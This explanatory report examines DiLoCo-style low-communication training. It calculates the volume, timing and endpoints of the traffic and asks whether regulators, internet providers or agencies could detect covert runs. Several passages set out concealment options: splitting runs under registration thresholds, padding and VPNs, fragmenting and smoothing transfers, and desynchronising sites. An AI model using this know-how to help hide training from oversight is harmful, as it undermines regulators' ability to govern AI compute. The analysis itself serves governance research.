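# Network traffic from low-communication AI training, and whether outsiders can detect it

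## What distributed training sends over the internet and who can see it

Low-communication methods train a single AI model on groups of computers that are far apart and exchange data only occasionally. Developers normally train large models inside one data center, where very fast cabling connects thousands of accelerators (specialized chips for arithmetic, mostly graphics processors). With low-communication methods, ordinary internet connections may be enough. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two uses of the same algorithms. In distributed training, one organization coordinates several distant data centers, often because no single location can supply enough electricity. In decentralised training, many contributors pool their own hardware over the internet without a central coordinator.

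The traffic between the sites matters for enforcing AI regulation. Several laws and proposals attach duties to training runs above some amount of computation, and a regulator can enforce them only if it knows that the run exists. A run in one giant data center is easy to detect because, as Rahman (2026) points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, the site's power consumption and size expose it to grid monitoring and satellite imagery. But a developer could spread the hardware over many small sites, each below the size at which a rule would require registration. Kryś and colleagues discuss a version of this called "compute structuring", in which the developer divides a run among several cloud providers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens it to splitting payments to evade anti-money-laundering rules. Rahman argues that heat and electricity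 use would no longer reveal small sites, and that enforcement would have to rely on network monitoring and in-person inspections.

How large these training runs could become is disputed. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) judged training at the scale of the leading models to be technically feasible over the internet, but doubted that decentralized projects would gather enough hardware for it this decade. That doubt, which concerns pooling volunteers' machines, applies less to the case Rahman models, in which a well-funded developer buys the hardware without disclosing it. Both kinds of run leave at least one trace if the internet is the only link between sites, because the data the sites exchange to train a shared model has to cross it.

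### Why ordinary training needs constant contact

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps. At each step, the computer runs a batch of text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and computes a gradient, which lists, for each weight, how quickly the error would change if that weight increased slightly. An update rule called the optimizer then converts the gradient into a small change to every weight.

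Developers speed up training with data parallelism. They set up several full copies of the model, called replicas, on separate groups of accelerators and give each replica a different batch. Each replica computes its own gradient. The replicas then average their gradients in an exchange called an all-reduce, which gives every replica the same average. They all apply the same update, so they stay identical.

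The replicas have to average their gradients at every step because a gradient is accurate only near the weights at which it was computed. If two replicas each follow their own gradient for one step, they end up with different weights, and their next gradients describe two slightly different models. Since a gradient has an entry for every weight, each step moves an amount of data comparable to the model itself. The replicas also have to wait for each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google, 2026) explains that one slow participant delays the whole computation. Fast cabling makes this tolerable inside a data center, but over a household or office internet line, the accelerators would spend nearly all their time waiting.

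### One round of DiLoCo

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, avoids the problem by letting the replicas train separately for a while and then synchronizing them. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) developed it at Google DeepMind from earlier work on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without moving their data. Training proceeds in rounds. Here $\theta^{(t-1)}$ denotes the shared weights at the start of round $t$, $k$ is the number of replicas, and $H$ is the number of steps each replica takes alone. One round runs as follows.

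1. Each replica $i$ copies the shared weights: $\theta_i^{(t)} \leftarrow \theta^{(t-1)}$.
2. Each replica takes $H$ inner steps on its own portion of the training data, without contacting the others. The inner optimizer is AdamW, the usual choice for language models.
3. Each replica subtracts its final weights from the weights it started with. The difference is its pseudo-gradient, $\Delta_i^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}$.
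4. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, applies the average to the old shared weights and so produces the new ones, from which the next round starts.

Steps 3 to 5 make up the update rule:

$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}\right), \qquad \theta^{(t)} = \text{OuterOpt}\left(\theta^{(t-1)}, \Delta^{(t)}\right)$$

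Douillard and colleagues call the difference an "outer gradient". *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024), an open-source replication from the company Prime Intellect, uses the term "pseudo-gradient". It measures how far the replica's weights moved over $H$ steps. The outer optimizer treats it as a gradient, although it wasn't calculated by differentiating the error at one point. Optimizers subtract gradients, so taking the starting weights minus the ending weights makes the shared weights move in the direction the replicas moved.

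The simplest outer optimizer subtracts $\Delta^{(t)}$ as it stands, and the new shared weights are then just the mean of the replicas' weights. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total $v$ of past updates and lets it push the weights further in a direction that persists from round to round. In a common form, with learning rate $\eta$ and momentum $\mu$:

$$v^{(t)} = \mu v^{(t-1)} + \Delta^{(t)}, \qquad \theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \eta\left(\Delta^{(t)} + \mu v^{(t)}\right)$$

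If a weight starts the first round at 1.00 and two replicas finish with it at 0.90 and 0.94, their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Plain averaging would set the shared weight to 0.92. With Jaghouar and colleagues' values, $\eta = 0.7$ and $\mu = 0.9$, the update is 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08), or about 0.106. This lowers the shared weight to about 0.894, which is below either replica's value. According to the Decoupled DiLoCo Team, this outer step produces much better models than plain averaging.

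Only step 4 requires the replicas to communicate. If each site already holds its share of the training text, the replicas send each other nothing during the inner steps. In the version by Jaghouar and colleagues, every site can carry out step 5 itself because all sites hold the same old weights and the same average. Douillard and colleagues used eight replicas and set $H$ to 500 in their main experiment. The resulting model was at least as good as one from conventional data parallelism, though it had only 150 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

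Traffic recurs throughout training because the workers have to exchange data repeatedly. Raising $H$ until only one exchange remained, at the very end of training, might help a developer avoid notice, but Douillard and colleagues call that case sub-optimal.

### Ways of sending less

DiLoCo itself reduces traffic by having the replicas exchange data less often, and a larger $H$ means fewer exchanges. *Pier* (2025), which addresses the same problem inside large computing clusters, distinguishes reducing how often replicas exchange data from reducing how much they send each time. The two approaches can be combined freely.

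Quantization reduces the data sent by encoding each entry of the pseudo-gradient at lower precision, such as 8 or 4 bits instead of 32. Sparsification sends only some of the entries, usually the largest. Both lose information, so they are often combined with error feedback, in which the sender stores the difference between what it computed and what it sent and adds it to a later update.

Streaming DiLoCo divides the weights into fragments and synchronizes them at different times within the round. For a given $H$ and precision, replicas send the same total amount of data as in plain DiLoCo, but peak traffic is lower because they don't send everything at once. They can also keep training while a fragment is in transit. An observer would see a series of smaller transfers instead of one large burst.

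Developers can instead split the model between sites, so that one site holds the first layers, the next holds the following ones, and no site needs enough memory for the whole model. The sites pass intermediate results forward and gradients back for every batch, so the traffic lacks the long pauses between DiLoCo rounds. Epoch AI explains that widening the model increases this traffic in proportion to the width but increases computation with the square of the width, so large models need less traffic relative to their computation. Developers can also compress the intermediate results. Rahman's largest scenarios combine the two methods. Each small group of sites holds one replica of the model between them, and the groups synchronize with one another in rounds.

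### What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

A covert training operation would encrypt the pseudo-gradients it sends. The standard protection is TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) describes it as designed to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and forgery. An observer who copies the packets of a TLS connection can't tell from the encrypted contents whether they hold weights, a film or a company's accounts.

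Even when traffic is encrypted, an observer can see the source and destination addresses, because the network needs both to deliver packets. The observer can also record when each packet passes and count its bytes. *Effects of Pervasive Encryption on Operators* (Moriarty and Morton, 2018), a survey for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards, states that encrypted content has effectively the same length as the original, and that its bitrate and pacing depend on the application and do not change much under encryption. The encrypted transfer of a compressed pseudo-gradient is therefore about as large as the pseudo-gradient itself and takes place at about the time the round ends.

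Senders can obscure the size and timing of their traffic. Many protocols allow padding, extra bytes that disguise the true length of the data, and some carry several streams over one connection, so the timing no longer reflects any single application. A virtual private network between two sites merges everything they send each other into a single encrypted stream. Such links don't stand out, because steady encrypted transfers between data centers are now common. Moriarty and Morton recount that Google, Yahoo and others began to encrypt traffic between their own data centers after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance.

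Another clue is the server name, which a web browser usually sends unencrypted when it opens a TLS connection. It helps an operator recognize a video service but would help less with distributed training, because the name is optional and the software at two private sites has no need to send one. If the software does send a name, the IETF's *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* now provides a way to hide it, but warns that the server's address or an unencrypted lookup of the name can still reveal the destination.

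So an observer has endpoints, sizes and times to work with. Moriarty and Morton write that packet headers and sizes typically allow high accuracy, but that accuracy falls as encryption covers more layers of each packet. Neither statement is about AI training.

### Who can watch, and from where

An observer's view of the traffic depends on their position and on how the replicas exchange data. In Jaghouar and colleagues' peer-to-peer setup, the sites communicate directly with one another, without a master machine. Decoupled DiLoCo instead uses a central synchronizer, which collects fragments from every replica and sends updated ones back.

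An access provider sells a site its internet connection. If the site has only one, the provider carries every update that enters or leaves and can see the volume, the times and the addresses at the other end. It also knows the customer's name and street address, but it does not see the rest of the training run. If the customer exchanges updates only with a central synchronizer, the provider sees one remote address and cannot tell from that how many other sites take part.

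Backbone operators carry traffic over long distances between other companies' networks, and internet exchanges are facilities where networks hand traffic to each other. Operators of either can see parts of many sites' traffic, mixed with that of a vast number of unrelated users. They can see traffic between two sites only if it crosses their equipment, and the two directions of a connection may take different routes, so an operator may see only one of them. Operators see IP addresses but generally don't know which subscribers are using them, and they often record summaries or samples of the traffic rather than every packet to keep the load manageable.

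A cloud company that rents out machines has one advantage, because it knows which customers have accelerators and can usually tell how heavily they are used. It could combine this with the volume of data leaving the machines and the addresses that receive it, which are the signals Kryś and colleagues suggest for detecting compute structuring. They expect detection to be difficult unless cloud providers share information. The international test by Jaghouar and colleagues shows why, since its four replicas ran in Canada, Finland and two American states, each with a different cloud provider. A storage host could see far more if the replicas left their updates in a shared online folder for the others to collect, because every upload and download of the run would then pass through one company. A developer who owns the machines and connects them directly uses neither a cloud host nor a storage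 host.

Intelligence agencies may be able to combine these partial views. *Confidentiality Threat Model* (Barnes et al., 2015), an analysis of mass surveillance for the internet's standards community, describes an attacker with access at many points in the network, and calls an attack passive when it reads traffic without altering it. An agency with such access could notice that addresses in several countries exchange similar amounts of data at the same times, which no single provider would see. But traffic between two sites abroad may never pass a link that the agency can tap. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, says that both internet providers and intelligence agencies could search for covert training. It warns that competent adversaries might defeat the providers' search for suspicious transfers, and it doesn't specify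 how the agencies would search.

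## Calculating the volume, timing and direction of the traffic

Anyone who knows the design of a training run can calculate in advance the traffic an outside observer would record. The inputs are the size of the model, the degree of compression, the number of replicas, the length of a round and the way the replicas exchange updates. In the running example, 16 replicas, each at its own site, train a model with 70 billion weights, or parameters. Each 20-minute round has 100 inner steps of 12 seconds.

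These sites would be fairly small. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a study of how DiLoCo performs as models grow, assumes that one chip sustains 300 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a site needs about 117 chips to process a million tokens in each 12-second step.

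### The size of one update

The payload $S$, in bytes, is

$$S = \frac{N\,b}{8\,c}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $b$ is the number of bits per parameter before compression, and $c$ is the compression ratio. The 8 converts bits to bytes. In the example, an uncompressed update takes up 280 GB at 32 bits per parameter and 140 GB at 16 bits. Quantizing it to 4 bits brings it down to 35 GB.

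In a sparse update, the sender has to transmit the position of each entry as well as its value. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided the update into blocks of 4,096 entries and sent the 64 largest from each. Each value took 2 bits and each position took 12, which is enough to number 4,096 places. This shrank a block from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × 14 = 896 bits, a ratio of 146. At that ratio, the payload in the example is about 1.9 GB, six-sevenths of which is positions. A more efficient encoding could in theory describe each position in about 7.4 bits, but Lidin and colleagues found that coming close to this limit added too much overhead.

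A compression ratio depends on the baseline used. A 1.9 GB payload is 146 times smaller than a 32-bit update but 73 times smaller than a 16-bit one. Published figures may also leave out part of the traffic. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), each worker uploads one sparse update per round and downloads one sparse aggregate, but the reported payload covers only the upload. Calculating the traffic on a site's line from the payload also requires knowing how the sites exchange their updates.

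### What each site sends and receives

In a ring all-reduce, the sites form a circle and each divides its update into $R$ equal pieces, where $R$ is the number of replicas. Each site sends one piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum along. After $R-1$ of these transfers, each site holds one finished piece of the total. Another $R-1$ transfers carry the finished pieces around the circle until every site has all of them. Each site has then sent $2(R-1)$ pieces of size $S/R$ and received the same amount:

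$$V_{\text{ring}} = \frac{2(R-1)}{R}\,S$$

With 16 replicas, that is 1.875 payloads in each direction. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* gives the same expression as a lower bound for any all-reduce, so at least one participant has to carry this much. The factor is 1 for two sites and approaches 2 as the ring grows. In simulations from *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the line speed needed to keep accelerators busy 95% of the time rose from 1.9 to 3.3 Gb/s when the number of data centers rose from two to eight, close to the predicted factor of 1.75. The simulation has the ring formula built in, so this result checks the arithmetic but doesn't measure real traffic.

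On a ring, a site sends to one neighbor and receives from another, so its access provider sees only two of the other 15 sites. An all-reduce can also spread the same volume across all pairs of sites. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme in which each participant averages one part of the model. The others send that participant their updates for that part and get the average back. If all parts are equal, each site still sends and receives $2(R-1)/R$ payloads but contacts every other site. Diskin and colleagues designed the scheme for volunteers with unequal connections, and participants with faster lines can average larger parts. Traffic volumes would then differ between sites.

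Summing updates around a ring works less well when they are sparse, because each replica selects different entries and the sum has more non-zero entries than any single update. If each replica sends 64 of every 4,096 entries, the sum of 16 updates could fill a quarter of all positions. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an all-gather, in which each site obtains all the other updates and adds them up itself. If the sites pass the updates around a ring, each one sends and receives $R-1$ payloads. If they use a shared online store, as in Covenant-72B, each site uploads its update once and downloads the other $R-1$. With 16 sites, each one therefore downloads 15 times as much data as it uploads.

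The amount each site downloads in an all-gather grows with the number of replicas, while ring traffic per site levels off. In the example, with up to 36 replicas, each site downloads less in an all-gather of 1.9 GB payloads than in a ring with 4-bit updates. With more replicas, each site downloads more in the all-gather, even though its updates are more heavily compressed.

A central server reduces each site's traffic to one payload sent and one received, but the server has to receive and send $R$ payloads. With 16-bit updates, the server in the example would average about 15 Gb/s in each direction. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* runs its synchronizer on ordinary processors, so the busiest address in a training run may have no AI accelerators behind it. The paper also divides the synchronizer into parts, one for each replica. If those parts were at different sites,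 they would also have to exchange data with one another.

Replicas can also average in pairs. With 16 replicas, four exchanges with four different partners produce the exact average, because each exchange doubles the number of updates included in a site's result. Each site therefore sends and receives four payloads. With a single exchange per round, each site sends and receives only one payload, but the replicas end up with different weights, and Diskin and colleagues note that such decentralized methods often need more training steps.

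| Arrangement | Payloads sent per site | Payloads received per site | Remote addresses a site contacts |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Ring all-reduce | 2(R−1)/R | 2(R−1)/R | Two neighbors |
| All-reduce with a part assigned to each site | 2(R−1)/R | 2(R−1)/R | All other sites |
| All-gather around a ring | R−1 | R−1 | Two neighbors |
| All-gather through a shared store | 1 | R−1 | The storage host |
| Central server | 1 | 1 | The server |
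| Pairwise exchange, exact average | log₂ R | log₂ R | log₂ R partners |

### Average rate and duty cycle

A round lasts as long as its inner steps plus any time the accelerators spend waiting for the exchange to finish. If $\tau$ is the time per inner step and $w$ is the waiting time, then

$$T = H\tau + w, \qquad \text{mean rate} = \frac{8V}{T}, \qquad \text{duty cycle} = \frac{8V}{B\,T}$$

Here $V$ is the number of bytes a site sends in one round and $B$ is the transfer speed in bits per second. The same formulas apply to the bytes it receives. The mean rate equals the transfer speed times the duty cycle, so a faster line makes the bursts shorter and more intense but leaves the average the same.

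The table below applies these formulas to the example, with $T$ fixed at 20 minutes, which gives 72 rounds a day. The last column shows how long the transfer would take on a 10 Gb/s line.

| Method | Sent / received per round | Mean rate out / in | Volume per day out / in | Burst at 10 Gb/s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16-bit ring | 263 / 263 GB | 1.75 / 1.75 Gb/s | 18.9 / 18.9 TB | 210 s |
| 4-bit ring | 66 / 66 GB | 440 / 440 Mb/s | 4.7 / 4.7 TB | 53 s |
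| 16-bit, central server | 140 / 140 GB | 930 / 930 Mb/s | 10.1 / 10.1 TB | 112 s |
| 146-fold compression, shared store | 1.9 / 28.8 GB | 13 / 190 Mb/s | 0.14 / 2.1 TB | 1.5 s out, 23 s in |

The duty cycle is 17.5% for the 16-bit ring and about 4% for the 4-bit ring. With 146-fold compression, data flows in for about 2% of the round and out for about 0.1%. Packet headers and retransmissions would add a few percent to all the volumes.

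The figure for the 4-bit ring is a low estimate, because it assumes sites also send the partial sums and final averages at 4 bits. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, compressed each replica's update to 4 bits but summed the updates at 32-bit precision. If sites sent their updates at 4 bits and returned the averages at 16, the mean rate in the example would be about 1.1 Gb/s instead of 440 Mb/s.

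Sites also transfer data that isn't part of an update. Little of this is training text. At four bytes per token, a site in the example uses 400 MB of text per round, or 2.7 Mb/s on average, and it can download the text in advance. A replica that joins late or restarts after a long failure needs much more data. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, it has to copy the weights and the inner optimizer's state, which together are three times the size of the model, from another replica. In the example, that is a one-way transfer of 840 GB at 32-bit precision, which takes about 11 minutes at 10 Gb/s.

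The table's figures are for training that continues during the exchange, so $w$ is zero. In plain DiLoCo, the accelerators stop during the exchange. With the 16-bit ring and a 10 Gb/s line, the round would grow from 20 to 23.5 minutes and the mean rate would fall to about 1.5 Gb/s. On a 1 Gb/s line, the transfer would take 35 minutes and the round 55 minutes, so the accelerators would compute for only 36% of the round.

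*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce this waiting, reports that with plain DiLoCo in its low-bandwidth setting, accelerators computed for 36% of the time at 100 Mb/s and 53% at 200 Mb/s. The two figures fit the formula, since doubling the line speed halves the transfer time, which raises a share of 36% to 53%. On slow lines like these, the traffic hardly looks like occasional bursts. At 100 Mb/s, data would be flowing for nearly two-thirds of the round.

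### Why the peak stays high, and how fragments lower it

If the example used conventional data parallelism with a 16-bit ring, every site would send 263 GB every 12 seconds, which takes 175 Gb/s. DiLoCo sends the same amount once every $H = 100$ steps, so the mean rate and the daily total fall by a factor of $H$. A developer who wanted the exchange to finish within one step would still need a 175 Gb/s line, so the peak rate would be unchanged, and the line would be idle for the other 99 steps. A slower line would lower the peak, but training would wait longer for each exchange to finish.

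Training during the exchange relaxes the deadline only somewhat. According to *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, the streaming paper by Douillard and colleagues recommends an overlap of at most five steps, because the model gets worse when updates arrive later. Five steps take one minute in the example, and moving 263 GB in that time requires 35 Gb/s, which is still 20 times the mean rate. Overlap alone also barely helped at the low speeds tested in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, because the transfers lasted far longer than five steps. The share of time spent computing stayed at 36% at 100 Mb/s and rose from 53% to 54% at 200 Mb/s.

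Streaming DiLoCo lowers the peak by sending the update in fragments. With $P$ equal fragments, an exchange of $1/P$ of the data starts every $H/P$ steps. If the example model has 80 layers and each fragment contains four, there are 20 fragments, and a site sends about 13 GB every minute instead of 263 GB every 20 minutes. On a 10 Gb/s line, an observer would see a 10.5-second burst each minute, and the duty cycle would stay at 17.5%.

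If the site spreads each fragment's transfer over the five-step overlap, the pauses disappear. Each transfer lasts a full minute and ends just as the next begins, so the site sends a steady 1.75 Gb/s. This is the mean rate, so no schedule can lower the peak further without reducing the total data sent.

Fragments are rarely equal in size in practice. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* explains that fragments made of whole layers can leave some steps with nothing to send if the model has fewer layers than there are steps in a round. Its method instead packs individual blocks of weights into fragments of similar size, so that the largest is at most a third larger than the best possible packing would allow. In the paper's models with 5 and 9 billion parameters, however, the table that converts tokens into numbers formed a much larger fragment of its own. This fragment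 would produce one larger transfer in every round unless the sender smoothed it out.

### Doubling the replicas, the model or the number of steps

The effect of a larger model or more replicas depends on whether the developer also buys more hardware. The table shows several changes to the 16-bit ring, again assuming that training doesn't wait for the exchange and that each replica processes a million tokens per step.

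| Change | Sent per site per round | Time between rounds | Mean rate per site |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 263 GB | 20 min | 1.75 Gb/s |
| 32 replicas, same hardware at each site | 271 GB | 20 min | 1.81 Gb/s |
| 32 replicas, same hardware in total | 271 GB | 40 min | 0.90 Gb/s |
| 140 billion parameters, same hardware | 525 GB | 40 min | 1.75 Gb/s |
| 140 billion parameters, twice the hardware | 525 GB | 20 min | 3.5 Gb/s |
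| 200 inner steps per round | 263 GB | 40 min | 0.88 Gb/s |

A larger model on the same hardware leaves the mean rate unchanged. The update is twice as big, but each step also takes twice as long. More generally, if a site performs $F$ useful operations per second and processes $D$ tokens per round, a round takes $6ND/F$ seconds. Substituting this for $T$ gives

$$\text{mean rate} = m\,\frac{b}{c}\cdot\frac{F}{6D}$$

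where $m$ is the number of payloads from the topology table. The number of parameters cancels out. For a given exchange method, the mean rate therefore depends on how fast the site computes and how many tokens it processes between exchanges. Model size determines how the traffic divides into bursts.

A developer who divides the same chips among 32 sites instead of 16 roughly halves the traffic at each site if the sites exchange updates in a ring. With an all-gather through a shared store, each site's uploads also halve, but its downloads stay at about 200 Mb/s because it collects twice as many updates in rounds that last twice as long.

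In practice, developers who train larger models also use more data, bigger batches and much more hardware, and Epoch AI has estimated the combined effect. If the training data grows in proportion to the model, a model $n$ times larger needs about $n^2$ times as much computation, and Epoch AI assumes the hardware grows by the same factor. The batch grows by about $n^{0.3}$. The time between exchanges then shrinks by a factor of $n^{0.7}$ while the payload grows by $n$, so the mean rate grows by $n^{1.7}$. For a model twice as large, the 20-minute rounds in the example would shrink to about 12 minutes, and the rate for a 16-bit ring would rise from 1.75 to about 5.7 Gb/s. A developer could offset this with stronger compression or a larger $H$, within the limits that experiments have found.

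### Splitting one replica between sites

When several sites hold different layers of one replica, they exchange intermediate results, called activations, and equally large gradients for every token. The rate in each direction across the boundary between two sites is

$$\text{boundary rate} = q\,d\,b$$

where $q$ is the number of tokens per second, $d$ is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token between layers) and $b$ is the number of bits per number.

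Covenant-72B, which is close in size to the example model, has a width of 8,192. A replica that processes a million tokens every 12 seconds handles about 83,000 per second. At 16 bits per value, this produces about 10.9 Gb/s in each direction, six times the mean rate of the 16-bit ring. A site in the middle of the chain has a boundary on either side, so it sends and receives twice as much. Raising $H$ doesn't reduce this traffic, because every token has to cross the boundary no matter how rarely the replicas synchronize. The stream pauses only briefly, while the first and last batches of a step pass through the chain. Epoch AI describes a method from the company Pluralis that shrinks activations by up to a factor of 100, which would reduce the rate in the example to about 110 Mb/s.

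*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) argues that splitting a model this way becomes easier as models get wider, which it calls the square-cube law. In its simplified example, each site multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices and sends the result to the next site. The multiplication takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, while the result contains only $n^2$ numbers. If $n$ doubles, there is eight times as much computation but only four times as much data to send. The site therefore spends longer computing for each byte it sends, so a slower connection can keep up.

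If the example model were twice as wide, each token would need roughly four times the computation but only twice the data. On the same chips, the replica would process a quarter as many tokens per second, and the boundary rate would drop from 10.9 to about 5.5 Gb/s. If the developer bought four times as many chips to keep the original pace, the boundary rate would instead rise to about 22 Gb/s. Widening the model therefore reduces traffic per unit of computation, but a larger covert run would still produce more traffic in total and be harder to hide.

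The square-cube law applies less clearly to exchanges between whole replicas. Ryabinin and colleagues write that data-parallel training doesn't scale as well, because its traffic grows with the number of parameters instead of the activations. Douillard and colleagues nevertheless cite the law in the streaming paper. They simulated models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters and found that Streaming DiLoCo needed a roughly constant 1 to 5 Gb/s to keep accelerators busy 95% of the time. The two positions are compatible once we account for batch size. With a fixed number of tokens per step, computation and update size both grow in proportion to the parameters, so the required rate stays constant. It falls only if the batch also grows and the hardware doesn't speed up to match.

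In combined runs like those in Rahman's largest scenarios, both kinds of traffic cross the same line. If four sites share each replica in the example, and each site synchronizes its layers only with the sites that hold the same layers in other replicas, each site's part of the 16-bit ring would average about 0.44 Gb/s. Without compression, the continuous traffic would add 11 Gb/s in each direction at the ends of the chain and 22 Gb/s in the middle, so DiLoCo's periodic exchanges would be only a small part of each site's traffic.

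## Experiments on how far the traffic can be reduced and smoothed

In theory, a developer can shrink or smooth the traffic almost without limit by synchronizing less often, compressing updates more heavily or splitting them into smaller fragments. Experiments show how much worse the model gets as a result. Most of them measure model quality by training real models, but the line speeds they report usually come from simulations. The models are also small, with at most 9 billion parameters in the quality comparisons below, compared with 70 billion in the running example.

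### Small transfers at every step

In Streaming DiLoCo, a replica has already changed its own copy of a fragment by the time the average comes back, so the method blends the two versions. In the later experiments of *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, overwriting the local version with the average worked best with more than a few replicas.

Sarfi and colleagues isolated the effect of sending updates in fragments. They trained eight replicas of a model with about 1 billion parameters. The replicas exchanged either the whole compressed update every 15 steps or a third of it every five. The final loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, differed between the two methods only in the fourth decimal place. Sending thirds reduced the largest transfer from 35 MB to 11.7 MB but left the total unchanged.

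Decoupled DiLoCo goes further by dividing the model into 24 fragments and synchronizing each of them once every 24 steps, so every replica sends one fragment and receives one at every step. Each exchange may take two steps, so two fragments are always in transit and the traffic no longer has the long gaps that DiLoCo leaves between rounds.

This smoother traffic can also be heavier. The whole model is sent over the line every 24 steps, compared with every 100 in the running example. With this schedule, the example's mean rate would rise from 1.75 to about 7.3 Gb/s for the 16-bit ring, and from 440 Mb/s to about 1.8 Gb/s for the 4-bit ring.

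The paper's appendix compares the line speeds that different methods need for a simulated model with 5 billion parameters. The table shows the line speed at which accelerators in eight data centers would spend 95% of their time computing.

| Method | Steps of 1 second | Steps of 5 seconds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conventional data parallelism | 198 Gb/s | 40 Gb/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit | 3.3 Gb/s | 0.68 Gb/s |
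| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit | 0.84 Gb/s | 0.17 Gb/s |

The drop from 198 to 0.84 Gb/s is a factor of about 236. Rarer, overlapped exchanges account for a factor of 60, and 4-bit compression for the remaining factor of four. But the absolute speeds look low. In a 4-bit ring, each of eight sites would send about 4.4 GB every 24 steps, which averages roughly 1.4 Gb/s if each step takes one second. The paper's description of the simulation doesn't explain the gap, so the ratios between methods are safer to rely on than the speeds.

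In its one test over real distances, the Google team trained a model with 12 billion parameters using eight replicas across four regions of the United States, without reserving extra bandwidth. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight replicas in one data center, and each exchange fit within a single step. Conventional data parallelism over the same distances was more than 10 to 20 times slower, although the team calls this comparison somewhat contrived. The test shows that the method works between distant sites, but the paper reports only step times, not link speeds or traffic volumes. By calculation, one of 24 equal fragments of this model would be 1 GB at 16 bits per parameter.

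The smoothing did little harm to the models. At 9 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight replicas averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks and 55.3 on vision benchmarks, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for conventional training. Dividing a smaller model into fragments in different ways also made little difference to its quality, so a developer has considerable freedom to choose transfer sizes that attract less attention. The team also tried splitting individual blocks of weights, which would break up the one oversized fragment that its usual method leaves. This was competitive with the other schemes, but the team left it out of the final experiments because it was more complex to implement and made debugging harder.

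### Sites that drift apart

Decoupled DiLoCo also makes traffic from different sites less simultaneous, which makes it harder for an agency to link the sites by timing. At each step, a replica sends the central synchronizer a short status message with its step count and the number of tokens it has processed. The synchronizer waits for a minimum number of replicas to report, then collects the current fragment from those that did and leaves out the rest. If one site fails, the others continue to train and communicate.

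The team tested how independently the replicas could run. It trained a 2-billion-parameter model on eight replicas, four using one generation of chips and four using another. The slowest replicas ran 18% behind the fastest, and the team added another 10% of artificial variation. When the synchronizer waited for all eight replicas, they did useful work only 84% of the time. When it went ahead as soon as one replica reported, they never waited, but the average vision score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A grace period of up to one step, during which other replicas could still join, brought the score back to 37.0 without making the replicas wait.

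Sites can therefore run at different speeds, but good results still depended on many of them contributing to the same exchange. An agency comparing traffic between sites couldn't expect transfers to start at exactly the same moment, but it could look for ones that start within about a step of each other.

The set of sites can also change during training. In another test with a 2-billion-parameter model, four replicas trained throughout and up to 12 more joined and left in a simulated day-night cycle. In the largest version, training took 62% of the original time, with almost the same benchmark scores. The addresses involved in such a run would vary over the day, and each returning replica would begin with a large one-way download.

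### Where compression starts to damage the model

Decoupled DiLoCo also measured how coarsely replicas can round their updates. It trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens, with frequent simulated hardware failures, and varied only the number of bits used for each entry in an update.

| Bits per entry | Change in loss | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
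| 16 | baseline | 55.4 | 36.6 |
| 4 | +0.09% | 55.3 | 34.4 |
| 2 | +32% | 42.6 | 5.3 |
| 1 | +83% | 37.3 | 0.0 |

Using 4 bits barely lowered the model's performance, but using 2 bits ruined the model. About half of the drop in the vision score at 4 bits came from one benchmark, on which scores also varied widely between otherwise similar runs.

The test compressed the updates that parts of the synchronizer exchange. If every site hosts its own part, the internet traffic consists of these small updates. The sites could instead send their weights to a distant synchronizer, but the test doesn't show that those transfers would tolerate the same rounding.

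SparseLoCo, the method that Sarfi and colleagues developed, sends only a small share of the entries and still gets by with 2 bits for each. It uses error feedback, with a backlog $e$ of everything the replica hasn't yet sent:

$$e \leftarrow \beta e + \Delta, \qquad \hat{\Delta} = Q(\text{Top-}k(e)), \qquad e \leftarrow e - \hat{\Delta}$$

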